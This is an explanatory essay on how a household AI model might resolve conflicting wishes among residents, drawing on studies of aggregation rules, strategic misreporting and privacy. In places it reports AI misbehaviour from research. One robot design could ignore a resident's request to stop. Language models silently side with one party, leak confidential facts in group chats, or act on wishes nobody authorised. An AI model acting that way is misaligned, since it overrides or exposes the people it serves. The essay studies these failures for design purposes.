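Nobody in either study lived with a robot. Participants predicted how they would feel about a machine they had spent an afternoon with or had seen only with its power off. Their disagreements about bedrooms are probably real, because they already know how they feel about someone walking in. Their predictions of how much supervision they would tolerate are more doubtful. For example, some of Li and colleagues' participants said in a lab that they would train a robot for a month or two, but they might not keep it up at home.

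### Yes, no and maybe

The most direct evidence of how people settle such differences comes from a study at a science museum. In *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) gave parents and children booklets about a small robot called Haru and asked, for instance, whether it was okay for Haru to see the kitchen or to know that a boy was confused by his homework. Parent and child first answered alone by stamping "yes" or "no", then filled in the booklet again together and had to choose one answer. The analysis covered six families with children aged seven or older.

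When they answered separately, parents and children agreed on about half of the questions, and the children were much more willing to say yes. The table shows how often they agreed in each setting and whose original answer the joint answer matched. The last two columns add up to less than 100%, so they seem to cover only the questions on which parent and child had differed.

| Setting | Agreed beforehand (%) | Joint answer matched parent (%) | Joint answer matched child (%) |
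|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 54 | 30 | 60 |
| Homework | 50 | 38 | 44 |
| Child's bedroom | 57 | 64 | 20 |

Across all settings, the joint answers differed significantly from the children's own answers but not from the parents'. In the kitchen, the joint answers were closer to the children's, but with six families, a single talkative child could account for that. The bedroom result is the most striking because the parents mostly prevailed even in the child's own room. In conversation, parents gave way most readily when the matter was the child's responsibility, such as homework, and the child had a reason.

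The booklet offered two answers, yes and no, but the families added a third by stamping on the line between them. One boy made it a rule to stamp the middle whenever he said yes and his mother said no. He then tried to place a stamp slightly towards yes, which he called "total justice".

A "maybe" sometimes meant that the two people disagreed and sometimes that neither was sure. In other cases the answer depended on details. For example, a robot that could smell a rotting banana was fine, but one that could smell dirty underwear was not. One mother heard her daughter's "maybe" and proposed that they choose no. If Ana and Ben together answer "maybe", an assistant should find out why, since more information might settle their uncertainty or a question about details, but not a disagreement.

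A robot also can't act on a stamp placed on the middle line. One mother didn't want the robot Haru to see the kitchen in case she walked in naked, but her son wanted it to watch for burglars. They were happy to stamp the middle, but a camera is either on or off. When they read in the booklet how the robot would see the room and answered again, they stamped no.

Several parents also turned down information they might have wanted. One daughter said Haru should tell a girl's parents if she had eaten an extra cookie, but the daughter's mother didn't want a robot to "tattle" and preferred to hear the truth from her child. An assistant could similarly break a norm by telling Ana that Ben left his pans unwashed, even if Ana would like to know.

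### What people say in front of one another

Levinson and colleagues collected each person's view before the discussion, so they could see how answers changed when people talked together. Some of the children who changed their answers may simply have been persuaded. One mother refused to give her opinion first because she worried that her son would change his to match.

In most of the other studies, it is hard to tell whether residents who agreed had been persuaded or were being polite. Li and colleagues' households discussed the robot together, and Kraemer and colleagues' families often talked over tea at the dining table. Anyone with a complaint about another resident would have had to raise it in front of that person and a researcher. Cagiltay and colleagues interviewed parents and children separately about their daily activities, but brought them together for the design discussion that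 followed.

People also spoke for residents who weren't there. Two brothers in Li and colleagues' study ruled out keeping the robot in the living room because their father was always there and, they thought, wouldn't like it. This was considerate and probably right, but he might also have had a view on the basement, which they chose instead.

Anonymous posts have the opposite bias, since they come from people angry or frightened enough to ask strangers for help. How often residents of ordinary homes hide an objection from one another probably falls in the wide range between the dining-table evidence and the Reddit posts.

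The assistant should therefore ask Carmen privately whether she minds the robot passing her door at night, before the subject comes up at dinner. If she tells the assistant she does mind, and then tells Ana and Ben it's no trouble, the second answer isn't good evidence that she has changed her mind.

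## Choosing an action when residents' norms conflict

It is half past ten at Ana's, two dirty pans are in the sink, and nobody has settled who is right about them. The assistant still has to do something, even if that means leaving them there. Carmen's bedroom adjoins the kitchen, and she has just gone to bed. The table shows how each resident would score three options from 0 to 10. (The scores are illustrative.)

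| Option | Ana | Ben | Carmen | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the pans now | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Leave them to soak | 2 | 9 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| Wash them at seven in the morning | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

If the assistant follows the preference of Ana, who owns the home, it washes the pans now. If it maximizes the residents' total satisfaction, it leaves the pans to soak. If it picks the action that is best for the worst-off resident, it washes them at seven. The residents want the same things in all three cases, so someone has to choose the rule that decides the action.

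### Whether one person's points can count against another's

Adding up the scores assumes that a point means as much to Ana as to Carmen. Suppose each of Ana's points is worth 1.5 of anyone else's. The totals become 19 for washing now, 20 for soaking and 21 for washing at seven, so washing at seven wins. If each is worth three, washing now wins with 34. Soaking keeps its lead only while each of Ana's points is worth less than 1.25 of anyone else's, and no one could work out that figure from her own choices.

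Protecting the worst-off resident also requires comparing scores between residents, because the assistant has to work out who is worst off. If Ana marks so generously that ten points should come off all her scores, washing now has the highest minimum score, although her order of preference hasn't changed.

One way to avoid this problem is to put everyone's scores on the same scale. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each person's scores add up to the same amount. On that assumption, soaking still has the highest total at Ana's. This gives every resident an equal say, which seems fair, but it may badly misrepresent how much each of them cares. If Ben hardly minds what happens to the pans, scaling up the small differences between his scores gives them as much weight as Carmen's lost sleep.

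People who live together do make rough comparisons, and nobody at Ana's would think that Ben's mild dislike of running water outweighs Carmen lying awake until two. They compare consequences they can observe, such as lost sleep or pain. An assistant can do the same when the difference is large, but it can't justify choosing one action over another because their totals are 19 and 18. A simple check is to recalculate the totals with one resident's scores multiplied by 1.5, repeating this for each resident. If the winner ever changes, the assistant should treat the choice as undecided by the scores.

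The scores also mix what people would like with what they think others owe them. If Ana and Ben both wanted a charger from Carmen's closed bedroom, their combined scores could outweigh her objection. An assistant should therefore remove options that break strong norms about privacy or safety before scoring the rest.

### Rank, rooms and turns

Fixed priority needs no scores. KRATOS, an access-control system for smart homes by Sikder, Babun and colleagues (2019), gives every user a number, with 0 as the highest rank. In the version they built, owners had rank 0, other adults 1, guests 2 and children 3, and nobody could give a newcomer a higher rank than their own. The table shows what happens when one person sets the thermostat to 60–70 °F (about 16–21 °C) and another wants something else.

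| Ranks | Second person's range (°F) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First person ranks higher | 75–80 | 60–70, and both receive a notice |
| First person ranks higher | 65–75 | 60–70, unless the first person accepts the overlap of 65–70 |
| Equal | 75–80 | KRATOS proposes 67–75, and someone of higher rank decides if they don't both agree |
| Equal | 65–75 | 65–70, and both receive a notice |

The main advantage of fixed priority is that everyone can know in advance who will prevail. It is also fast, and it stops a weekend guest from changing the front-door code. Sikder and colleagues had 43 smart-home users, in 14 groups, set rules for shared devices. Their system, KRATOS, processed all 219 sets of rules, taking 0.2 to 1.2 seconds on average depending on the scenario. The reported 100% success rate shows only that KRATOS enforced its own rules, not whether users who lost to someone of higher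 rank thought the outcome was fair. Sikder and colleagues left a usability study for later.

At Ana's, Carmen would rank below her daughter and lose every outright conflict with her, whatever was at stake. Higher rank also tends to go to whoever sets up the system, who often already has more control over the home's devices. Averaging between residents of equal rank is fairer, but it works only for quantities, not for yes-or-no choices such as whether to wash a pan. Even for the thermostat, most of the proposed range of 67–75 °F lies outside what either person asked for.

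Residents can also divide authority by room or by owner. Sikder and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people who shared a home wanted separate roles for devices in private rooms. This works well when a decision's effects stay in one place. For example, if Ben decides about his workbench and Carmen about her sewing table, the assistant never has to compare their preferences.

Ana owns the home, Ben cooked in one of the pans, and all three residents share the kitchen, but Carmen hears the washing from her bedroom. It would help to assign authority by an action's effects instead of by the objects involved, so that Carmen decides how much noise reaches her bedroom at night. That rules out washing the pans now but still allows soaking them or washing them at seven.

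Taking turns avoids both rank and scores, because each resident decides on the same number of nights. It suits things that residents can have one at a time, such as the choice of radio station at breakfast. It works less well for the pans. Over three nights, Ana would have them washed at once on her night, and Ben and Carmen would each leave them to soak on theirs. That gives Ana 14 points, Ben 22 and Carmen 16, whereas washing at seven every night would give each of them 18. Ana and Carmen would both do better with this compromise, but no resident would choose it on their own night because it is nobody's first choice. A rota also treats all nights alike, so Ana's turn may fall on the night Carmen has a fever. Some norms can't rotate at all, since nobody would accept having a right to privacy only one night in three.

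### Weighing the reasons

None of these methods considers why residents want what they want. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have a robot weigh people's reasons against one another. Each reason is an "argument" with a base score τ between 0 and 1, and so is each option. Arguments can support or attack other arguments, and the robot adds its own observations as arguments too. To find how strong an argument α ends up, the robot adds the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers:

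$$E_\alpha=\sum_{\beta\text{ supports }\alpha}\sigma(\beta)-\sum_{\beta\text{ attacks }\alpha}\sigma(\beta)$$

The final strength σ then moves from the base score towards 1 if support is greater, or towards 0 if attack is greater:

$$\sigma(\alpha)=\begin{cases}\tau(\alpha)+\big(1-\tau(\alpha)\big)\dfrac{E_\alpha^2}{1+E_\alpha^2} & \text{if } E_\alpha>0\\[8pt]\tau(\alpha)-\tau(\alpha)\dfrac{E_\alpha^2}{1+E_\alpha^2} & \text{if } E_\alpha\le 0\end{cases}$$

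In the worked example, a robot gives an older patient balance and walking tests to assess frailty. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver wants the robot to repeat it because the robot sometimes measures badly and because people deserve a second chance. The patient is short of time and doesn't want to repeat anything. All the base scores are 0.5. For repeating, *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test.

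Then the patient loses balance in the standing test. This observation supports another argument, that the patient may fall, and raises its strength to 0.6. That argument attacks repeating, so *E* drops to −0.1. Repeating now has a strength of 0.495 and not repeating has a strength of 0.505, so the robot changes its decision.

Anyone can follow this arithmetic and see which reason determined the decision. New facts also take effect immediately, without retraining. In another example, the caregiver opposes repeating because too many patients are waiting. When some of them cancel, the caregiver lowers that reason's score from 0.9 to 0.6, and the decision reverses.

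However, people can score higher simply by giving more reasons. The caregiver prevailed at first only by giving two reasons against one. If Ana said that dirty pans smell and that she needs a pan at six, and Carmen said only that she couldn't sleep, equal base scores would again give 0.6 to 0.4 in Ana's favour. Carmen could equal Ana's score by adding that she'd be tired tomorrow, which is hardly a separate reason. Giving her sleep a higher base score would be more sensible, but then the assistant would be comparing people again. Civit and colleagues warn that giving more weight to a caregiver's expertise could reduce the patient's autonomy, and they suggest a future safeguard against people manipulating the result.

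Whoever chooses which arguments the robot considers has a large influence on what it does. Civit and colleagues ran every combination of active arguments for the case where the caregiver wants to repeat a test and the patient doesn't. The robot chose to repeat the test in 13% of combinations, but in 39% once they removed the arguments about falling. A bias towards caution makes sense in a clinic. But in a home, a developer who included noise after ten as an argument and left out smell would settle the disagreement about the pans for thousands of families.

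No one has tested the framework with real users in conflict. *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a way to derive base scores from each person's ranking of their reasons, but user studies are still to come. This would be better than having a designer pick the scores. However, a ranking can show only that Carmen cares more about sleep than about smells, not whether she cares about sleep more than Ana cares about clean pans, which is the comparison the assistant needs to resolve their conflict.

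### Why residents may exaggerate

Suppose the assistant asks the residents for their scores and promises to follow the highest total. Soaking leads washing at seven by 19 to 18. If Ana reports 0 for soaking instead of her true 2, soaking's total drops to 17 and the assistant washes at seven, which she prefers. Under the rule that protects the worst-off, Carmen could similarly get the assistant to leave the pans to soak by reporting 0 for washing at seven.

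An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that acts for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. When the robot serves only one person, both gain if it learns the truth, but when it serves several, each may gain by misleading it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with the same main title as the one on equal scales, applies a theorem by Allan Gibbard to the case of several people. A method for choosing the robot's action is immune to strategic behaviour only if it allows just two possible outcomes, lets a single person choose, or is a random mixture of these two kinds of method.

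A vote between washing now and soaking would therefore give residents no reason to exaggerate, but adding the compromise at seven would give them one. Drawing lots each night to choose who decides also avoids this problem, because the winner gets what they ask for. This favours taking turns, even though turns can miss compromises.

Residents can still mislead a robot that watches them instead of asking, because they can change their behavior to influence what it learns. In a small simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues quickly computed how one person should behave to shift the robot's conclusions in their own favor. Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters got it to post racist remarks in less than a day and gave up nothing to do so.

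Acting costs something when people have to live with what they do. Ben could leave his pans for three days to convince the assistant that he hates prompt washing-up, but he would have to cook around them. Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person *i* chooses behaviour $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\text{what the robot then does})\big]$$

where $R_i$ is that person's reward and β is how much the results of their own work matter to them compared with the robot's. Let *M* be the highest possible reward and γ the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. They prove that every method is immune if

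$$\beta>\frac{M}{\gamma}$$

This is because a person who pretends loses at least βγ and can gain at most *M* from the robot. In the table of pans, *M* is 10 and γ is 2 (the difference between Carmen's 8 and 6), so β has to exceed 5. If all nights matter equally, residents would have to deal with the pans themselves on more than five nights for every night the assistant does.

A home might meet that condition in the assistant's first week or two, but not once the assistant washes up every night, which is presumably what the residents got it to do. In the simulated grid, honesty was the best strategy only when β was above 100, though smaller values still help somewhat. In a vote with three people and three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to vote strategically if voting has no direct consequences. That falls to a ninth if the voter's own action matters as much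 as the result.

The model also assumes that everyone is selfish, which is too pessimistic for most families, and it overestimates how much housework reveals. When Ben leaves a pan dirty, he may have no objection to clean pans and just hate scrubbing, which no longer matters if a robot scrubs. Carmen has cooked only twice, so there is very little of her own work to observe.

Even honest behaviour shows only what each person likes best. Washing at seven is nobody's favourite, so an assistant that learned only from what each resident does with their own pans would never consider it. Fickinger and colleagues prove in their earlier paper that a robot in this position can keep missing the best joint choice for as long as it acts. Both papers suggest letting each person choose repeatedly, without rewarding options they have already picked, to reveal their second and third choices. In a kitchen,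 asking each resident for a full ranking would be simpler.

The most trustworthy evidence is therefore what residents did before the assistant took over a chore, when they had no reason to change their behaviour to influence it. An assistant should keep those early records and give less weight to what residents do after they learn that it adapts to them.

### What language models do without a rule

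If a developer doesn't specify how to combine residents' wishes, the assistant's model will choose a method itself. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested which method models choose. Each prompt gave two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint choice. The test used 1,000 sets of invented ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the option with the highest total rating differed from the option with the highest minimum rating. Three models each responded to three versions of every set, for a total of 18,000 responses.

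When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the rule, the models picked an option in 93% to 98% of the divided cases. When the user kept that decision, the models picked an option in less than 0.1% of cases and nearly always set out the alternatives and asked. When the user delegated the decision, the models always picked an option. The table gives the percentage of their choices that matched the highest total. Almost all their other choices protected the worse-off person.

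| Model | Invented ratings, not mentioned | Invented ratings, delegated | Film ratings, not mentioned | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

At Ana's, choosing the action with the highest total score means soaking the pans, and choosing the one with the best lowest score means washing them at seven. So whether she finds clean pans at breakfast could depend on which company's model the developer bought. It could also depend on chance, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. All three models were able to apply both rules, and did so correctly every time Du named one.

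These were two-person problems with explicit ratings, which no household provides. Du also treats the ratings as comparable between people, so the audit doesn't test whether a model would notice that they may not be. But the effect of keeping the decision is so large that a developer should include an instruction to keep it in every household assistant. The instruction needs careful wording because the user in Du's prompts was one of the two people affected, and an assistant that "asks the user" about the pans may be asking only Ben.

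Models are also too definite about a single person's wishes. Suppose Ben ranks four chores, from most to least wanted, as pans, bins, laundry and windows, and the assistant has time for either the pans and windows or the bins and laundry. His ranking doesn't settle which pair he'd prefer, because the first pair contains both his top chore and his bottom one. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tests four models on questions like this about rankings of 50 items. When the ranking determined an answer, the models were right 85% to 100% of the time. When it didn't, they said so in only 0% to 20% of responses. In the remaining responses, they nearly always chose the set containing the top-ranked item, even when that was the only item in the set and the other set had 20.

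Few of the responses mentioned that this was an assumption. Crediting those that did raised the scores by at most 17 percentage points. Letting the models write code made no difference, because they built the same assumption into the program. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but on one of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 then chose it even when there was enough.

All four models have since had successors, but the three newer models in Du's audit also committed to a choice almost every time unless told otherwise, so the behaviour has probably persisted. Hosseini and colleagues warn that agents acting on someone's behalf may do things the person never authorised and present them as that person's wishes. A developer can guard against this by having ordinary code compare the options under several rules and tell the model whether the rules favour the same one.

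### Conflicts that arise halfway through a task

An assistant may also meet a conflict only after it has started. In an example by Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *COMMET*, a robot is taking an apple to the sink and finds somebody washing their hands there. Their system, COMMET, distinguishes four such situations:

- the thing the robot needs is missing;
- someone is using the space or object;
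- an object is in the wrong state, such as a full container or a closed door;
- another person speaks to the robot or gives it a different instruction.

In each situation, the robot has four possible responses. At an occupied sink, for example, it can wait, speak to the person, look for another sink, or tell the user and wait for instructions. The user first chooses a response and one of three urgency levels for each of 20 sample scenes. A language model then predicts what this user would want in a new scene.

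COMMET classified 87% of test scenes correctly, compared with 74% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Among scenes that contained a conflict, COMMET got 77% right and GPT-4o 50%. Current models may well do better, but at COMMET's rate a robot would misjudge nearly one conflict in four. Li and colleagues also built a page where users could rate the predicted responses, but report no ratings.

A more serious weakness in a shared home is that COMMET follows only the preferences of the person who set the task. Li and colleagues write that if this user is in a hurry, the best response is to tell the other person to leave. By that standard, if Ben set the task and was late for work, the robot could order Carmen away from the kitchen sink. If she told it to stop, ignoring her would be one of its available responses.

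Unless someone is in danger, an assistant should wait for anyone in its way or go round them. It should also let any resident pause it, no matter who gave it the task, because a pause delays the task by a few minutes, while carrying on may do something nobody can undo. Pausing a task shouldn't give that resident control of it, though. If Ana asks for the washing-up to be done and Carmen stops it at half past ten, the assistant has learned that Carmen wants quiet now, and Ana's request still stands in the morning.

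### Making an interim choice safe

At Ana's tonight, the assistant only has to decide whether to wash the pans now. Leaving them to soak and washing them at seven both start with filling the pans with water and staying quiet. If the assistant does that, it can choose between those two options in the morning, when it may know more, and it doesn't have to decide tonight whether 19 really beats 18. Washing up now would disturb Carmen's sleep, and the assistant couldn't undo that.

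Whether an action can be reversed depends on details that the assistant has to check. A cast-iron pan will rust if left in water overnight, so the assistant should wipe it out and dry it. Some of the least reversible actions involve no objects, such as telling Ana who left the pan there, because the assistant can't make her forget it.

Waiting for the residents to agree also favors one of them. If the assistant leaves the pans to soak every night for a month, it has sided with Ben over Ana thirty times. It can therefore use an interim choice for one night, or perhaps a few, but then it needs a decision from the residents.

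The assistant should also apply its choice only to the task at hand. If it decides to let two pans soak, it shouldn't assume that it can leave the plates too. Nor should it treat a lack of complaints at breakfast as agreement, since Ana may just be polite. Most importantly, it must not count the results of its own actions as evidence of the residents' norms. If it soaks the pans for twenty nights and records what it finds in the sink each morning, it will conclude that the household prefers to soak pans, even though it left them there itself.

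Finally, the assistant should log what it did where all three residents can see it, for example on a kitchen screen instead of in an app on Ben's phone. The entry could read "Two pans soaking. Washing them at seven unless someone objects." Civit similarly proposes that robots that weigh reasons could work out their next decisions early, warn the user and wait for confirmation. Silence until seven is enough consent for washing pans, but for Carmen's post the assistant should wait until she says yes.

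The log should also record which rule the assistant used and who got their least preferred option. It should not record who left the pans, because it would then become a public list of Ben's offences. If the log shows that Ana got her last choice on 18 of the past 20 nights, the assistant has in effect made a house rule against her. It should then stop choosing alone and work out whether and how to tell the residents that they disagree.

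## Which conflicts to raise with residents, and how

On 18 of the past 20 nights, the assistant has left the pans to soak, which was Ana's last choice each time. She hasn't complained. The assistant can keep doing this (silent resolution), or it can raise the conflict by telling one or more residents that their norms differ so that they can decide.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Many couples live well with compromises they have never discussed. Ana may have decided years ago that Ben's pans aren't worth an argument, and Ben may take the bins out in the rain partly because he knows she puts up with them. If the assistant announces that they disagree about washing-up, they have to negotiate what they had been doing out of kindness, and the assistant can't take the announcement back.

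Sometimes the assistant can remove the conflict. If Ben only minds doing the scrubbing, he and Ana may have nothing left to disagree about once a robot does it, and a discussion would only revive the old argument.

Questions also take up people's time, and three people in one home probably differ over dozens of small things. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that repeated requests for approval can burden people, and that asking does little good if the person lacks the time, context or expertise to answer.

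### Reasons to tell them

When Ana puts up with Ben's pans, she knows she is doing it and can stop. She can't make that choice about a compromise she doesn't know the assistant has made for her. If she wants the heating at 20 °C, Ben wants it at 18 °C, and the assistant holds it at 19 °C, she may think the boiler is weak.

A silent compromise may also favour one side. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but half of their responses to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and 35% of the apparent compromises leaned to one side. For the buyer and seller, 62% of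 the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

The study used roles in a prompt rather than real residents, and another model graded the responses. Still, the gap between 96% and 50% suggests a simple precaution. Before the assistant acts, a developer can have the model answer a separate question about whether everyone's wishes can be met at once. Listing each resident's wishes under their own name may also help. The models picked a side more often when Lee and colleagues blended the two roles into one description.

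Some families want to settle conflicts themselves. In *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families use energy, a participant, Nicole, asked whom a device should obey when everyone wants to control it. She thought the family had to agree first on things like a comfortable temperature, because "someone always has to compromise."

Whether to raise a conflict therefore depends largely on what the residents already know. If Ana and Ben both know they disagree about the pans and have chosen not to resolve it, raising it adds little. But if a setting Ana has never heard of works against her, she can't object to it unless she is told.

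### A sum for ordinary conflicts

For everyday matters, the assistant can compare what a conversation would probably save with what it would cost. It should raise a conflict when

$$p\times h\times n\times s>c_{\text{interruption}}+c_{\text{exposure}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the conflict is real, *h* the harm on each occasion, *n* the number of occasions ahead, and *s* the chance that talking settles it. The right side is the bother of the question plus the embarrassment or resentment it may cause by revealing what somebody does or thinks. The harm should be net, so if a settlement would spare Ana some annoyance but give Ben extra work, *h* is her annoyance minus his extra work.

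The table applies this to two conflicts over the next four months. One point is the net harm from one soaking pan, and both conversations cost 7 points, 2 for interruption and 5 for exposure. (All the figures are illustrative.)

| Conflict | *p* | *h* | *n* | *s* | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's pans | 0.8 | 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 24 | 7 |
| Which way shoes face on the rack | 0.5 | 0.05 | 300 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 7 |

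The assistant should raise the pans and stay silent about the shoes, even though the shoes come up six times as often.

### When the inputs are guesses

The assistant can count occasions fairly well, but it has to guess most of the other inputs. For the pans, any one input could be less than a third of its estimate without changing whether the assistant should raise the conflict. But errors in several inputs multiply. If all four were 25% lower, the saving would be 7.6, which is barely enough to justify raising it, and if they were 30% lower, the saving would be 5.8, which is too little.

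The shoes are closer to the threshold. Increasing the harm from 0.05 to 0.08 gives 7.2, and nobody could tell those two values apart by watching Ana glance at the rack. But a mistake this close to the threshold matters little. By the original figures, raising the shoes with residents would waste 2.5 points, equal to the annoyance of two or three soaking pans.

A single estimate can also leave out an unlikely but serious possibility. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the harm is 0.05, and a 10% chance that it is 0.5 because Carmen sees poorly and trips over shoes that stick out. The average harm is then 0.095, the saving becomes 8.6, and the assistant should speak up. Better still, it should check whether she stumbles there, because how it responds to a risk of falling shouldn't depend on this calculation at all.

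The costs are guesses too, and whoever sets them decides how often the assistant stays silent. A company that worries about annoying its customers might set a high cost of interruption for every home. Residents could set the cost themselves. One adult in the design workshops for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025) wanted a slider for how much the assistant plans before it asks. In a shared home, each resident would need their own slider, so that Ben's dislike of questions doesn't stop the assistant from consulting Ana.

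### Cases the sum should not decide

Ben asks the assistant to clear out the spare room, and there is a 10% chance that Carmen wants to keep a box of old letters. Losing it would count as 60 points of harm to her and could happen only once, and asking would settle the question nine times in ten. That gives 0.1 × 60 × 1 × 0.9 = 5.4, which is less than 7, so the assistant would throw the letters out without asking. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives a permanent loss the same weight as sixty dirty pans. The assistant should use fixed rules for this kind of case and four others.

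| Case | What the assistant should do | Whom it should speak to |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Make things safe at once and explain afterwards | Everyone at risk |
| An act nobody can undo | Wait until the person who stands to lose something agrees | That person first |
| One person's body, belongings or private space | Follow that person's wishes, whatever the others want | That person alone |
| A burden that always falls on the same person | Raise the pattern instead of one incident | That person alone, then everyone if they agree |
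| Signs that someone is afraid of another resident | Avoid raising the conflict or mediating | The frightened person alone, and only if nobody else can hear or read it |

When something is dangerous, the assistant should act before discussing it. If Ben leaves the gas on under an empty pan, the assistant should turn the gas off, or shout a warning if it can't. It doesn't need to announce who left the gas on.

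When a matter concerns one person's body, that person should decide it, whatever the other residents want. If Ana asks the assistant to tell her whenever Carmen skips a blood-pressure tablet, it should ask Carmen alone whether she wants Ana to know, even though Ana may be right to worry. The same goes for Carmen's post and her bedroom, except in an emergency.

Repeated burdens are easy to miss because the calculation covers one conflict at a time. Suppose Carmen gives way on five small matters, including the radio and the noise at night, and each would save 4.5 points. None reaches 7 alone, but together they come to 22.5. The assistant should ask Carmen whether she minds, because she may be content, and should ask in private, because she may not want her daughter to know if she isn't.

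When one resident is afraid of another, the assistant can rely on almost none of its estimates of the benefits and risks of raising a conflict. A frightened person may agree to anything, so a discussion can seem to settle the conflict when it has only stopped them from objecting. Exposing the disagreement could also lead to violence. A resident may be afraid if they withdraw every objection when another resident comes home, ask the assistant to delete ordinary requests, or keep asking who can see them. Each of these has innocent explanations, and the assistant can't diagnose abuse. But it can avoid treating what the person says in front of the other resident as consent, and keep the matter off shared screens. In private, it can offer information about where to get help and let them decide what to do. If someone is in immediate danger, it should call the emergency services if it can.

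A private conversation with one resident is safe only if the others can't read it later. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but came to involve other people. Some people who shared an account left out sensitive details or deleted their history in case others looked. Co-users read the visible histories to check on one another, and private messages about a disagreement could later be used in a confrontation.

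Ben set up the assistant in Ana's home, so his account may give him access to everyone's history. Before an assistant invites anyone to confide in it, its developer needs to build a channel that the account holder can't open. This advice comes from reasoning about the risks, not from trials with frightened people, so developers should check it with organisations that support victims of abuse.

The review also shows that researchers have tested little of this. Chen and colleagues identified 118 cases of risk, only six of them in households. Studies had built or tested a response to 27% of these cases and only suggested one for another 59%.

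### Asking about the task instead of the person

When the assistant does raise the issue of the pans, it can ask, "When should I wash pans left after dinner?" Anyone can answer this without defending themselves. If the assistant says, "Ana is unhappy that Ben leaves his pans," it is reporting on both of them, and either may feel betrayed.

Telling one resident what another did is risky even when the assistant believes it is right. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a video-based study of a family healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, warns that people may trust robots too much. If the assistant told Ana that Ben had left 16 pans, she might believe it over Ben, even if it had mistaken her evenings for his.

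In a home of three, even a carefully worded question can reveal who is bothered. If the assistant asks the group "Does anyone mind noise after ten?", the others will know it means Carmen, whose bedroom adjoins the kitchen. The assistant should first ask her alone whether it may bring up the noise. A child in the *Plural Voices* workshops asked for a similar courtesy: "It should ask if it's okay to speak privately before answering."

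Another option is to ask all three residents the same question separately, so that no one can infer anything from being asked. For the pans, this would raise the penalty for interruption from 2 to 6 points but might lower the penalty for exposure from 5 to 1, in which case the total would stay at 7. Each person could also answer without the others listening.

Timing matters too. Half past ten at night is too late for Carmen, and Ben would need some time after Ana has sighed at the sink. A quiet weekend breakfast without guests would probably suit all three.

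### How much assistants give away in groups

Even a tactful question can go wrong if the model adds a private reason. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 562 invented workplace group chats. The assistant speaks for one employee and has notes from that person's private conversations. The notes mix sensitive facts, such as a health condition, with useful ones, such as a wish to avoid extra work. At the end of each chat, a colleague asks the assistant something. In that example, a good answer turns down the extra work without revealing the health condition. Another model judged the answers and counted strong hints as leaks.

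Ruzzetti and colleagues first compared private replies to one colleague with replies to the group. In both versions, a note named the people who shouldn't receive the sensitive information. The table gives the percentage of replies that leaked it anyway.

| Model | Reply to one person | Reply to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0 | 63.4 |
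| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.9 |

Without the note, a condition closer to life at home, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of group chats. The strictest privacy prompt cut this to 9.3%, but the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%. With a prompt that took it through a privacy check step by step, the model leaked slightly more often (12.9%) but also gave useful answers more often (72%). The small model Qwen3 8B still leaked in 33% of chats with that check. A developer who runs a small model inside the robot for privacy may therefore make leaks between residents more likely.

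Ruzzetti and colleagues tested models on who was in the chat, who already knew the secret and who should hear it. In many of the cases where the stronger models had leaked the secret, they answered all of these questions correctly. Asking a model to be discreet is therefore a weak safeguard. It is safer to have ordinary code remove anything a listener shouldn't hear before the model writes its reply.

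The test didn't include family groups, where a leak can do either less or more harm than in an office. Ana already knows most of Ben's secrets, so many leaks that would matter at work would be harmless between them. But she also lives with him, so learning that he had complained about her mother could do more harm than a colleague learning about his bad back.

### What to remember, and for whom

Code can filter memories only if each one is labelled with who may see it. *AIM* (Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that labels each fact as private to one user or public. The search leaves out other users' private memories before the model sees any results. The system was tested on 672 invented interactions by 93 users in coding, customer support, education and travel planning. The best model labelled 96.0% of memories correctly. Deciding whether to create, read,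 update or delete a memory was harder, and the best model was right 58.8% of the time by the strictest measure.

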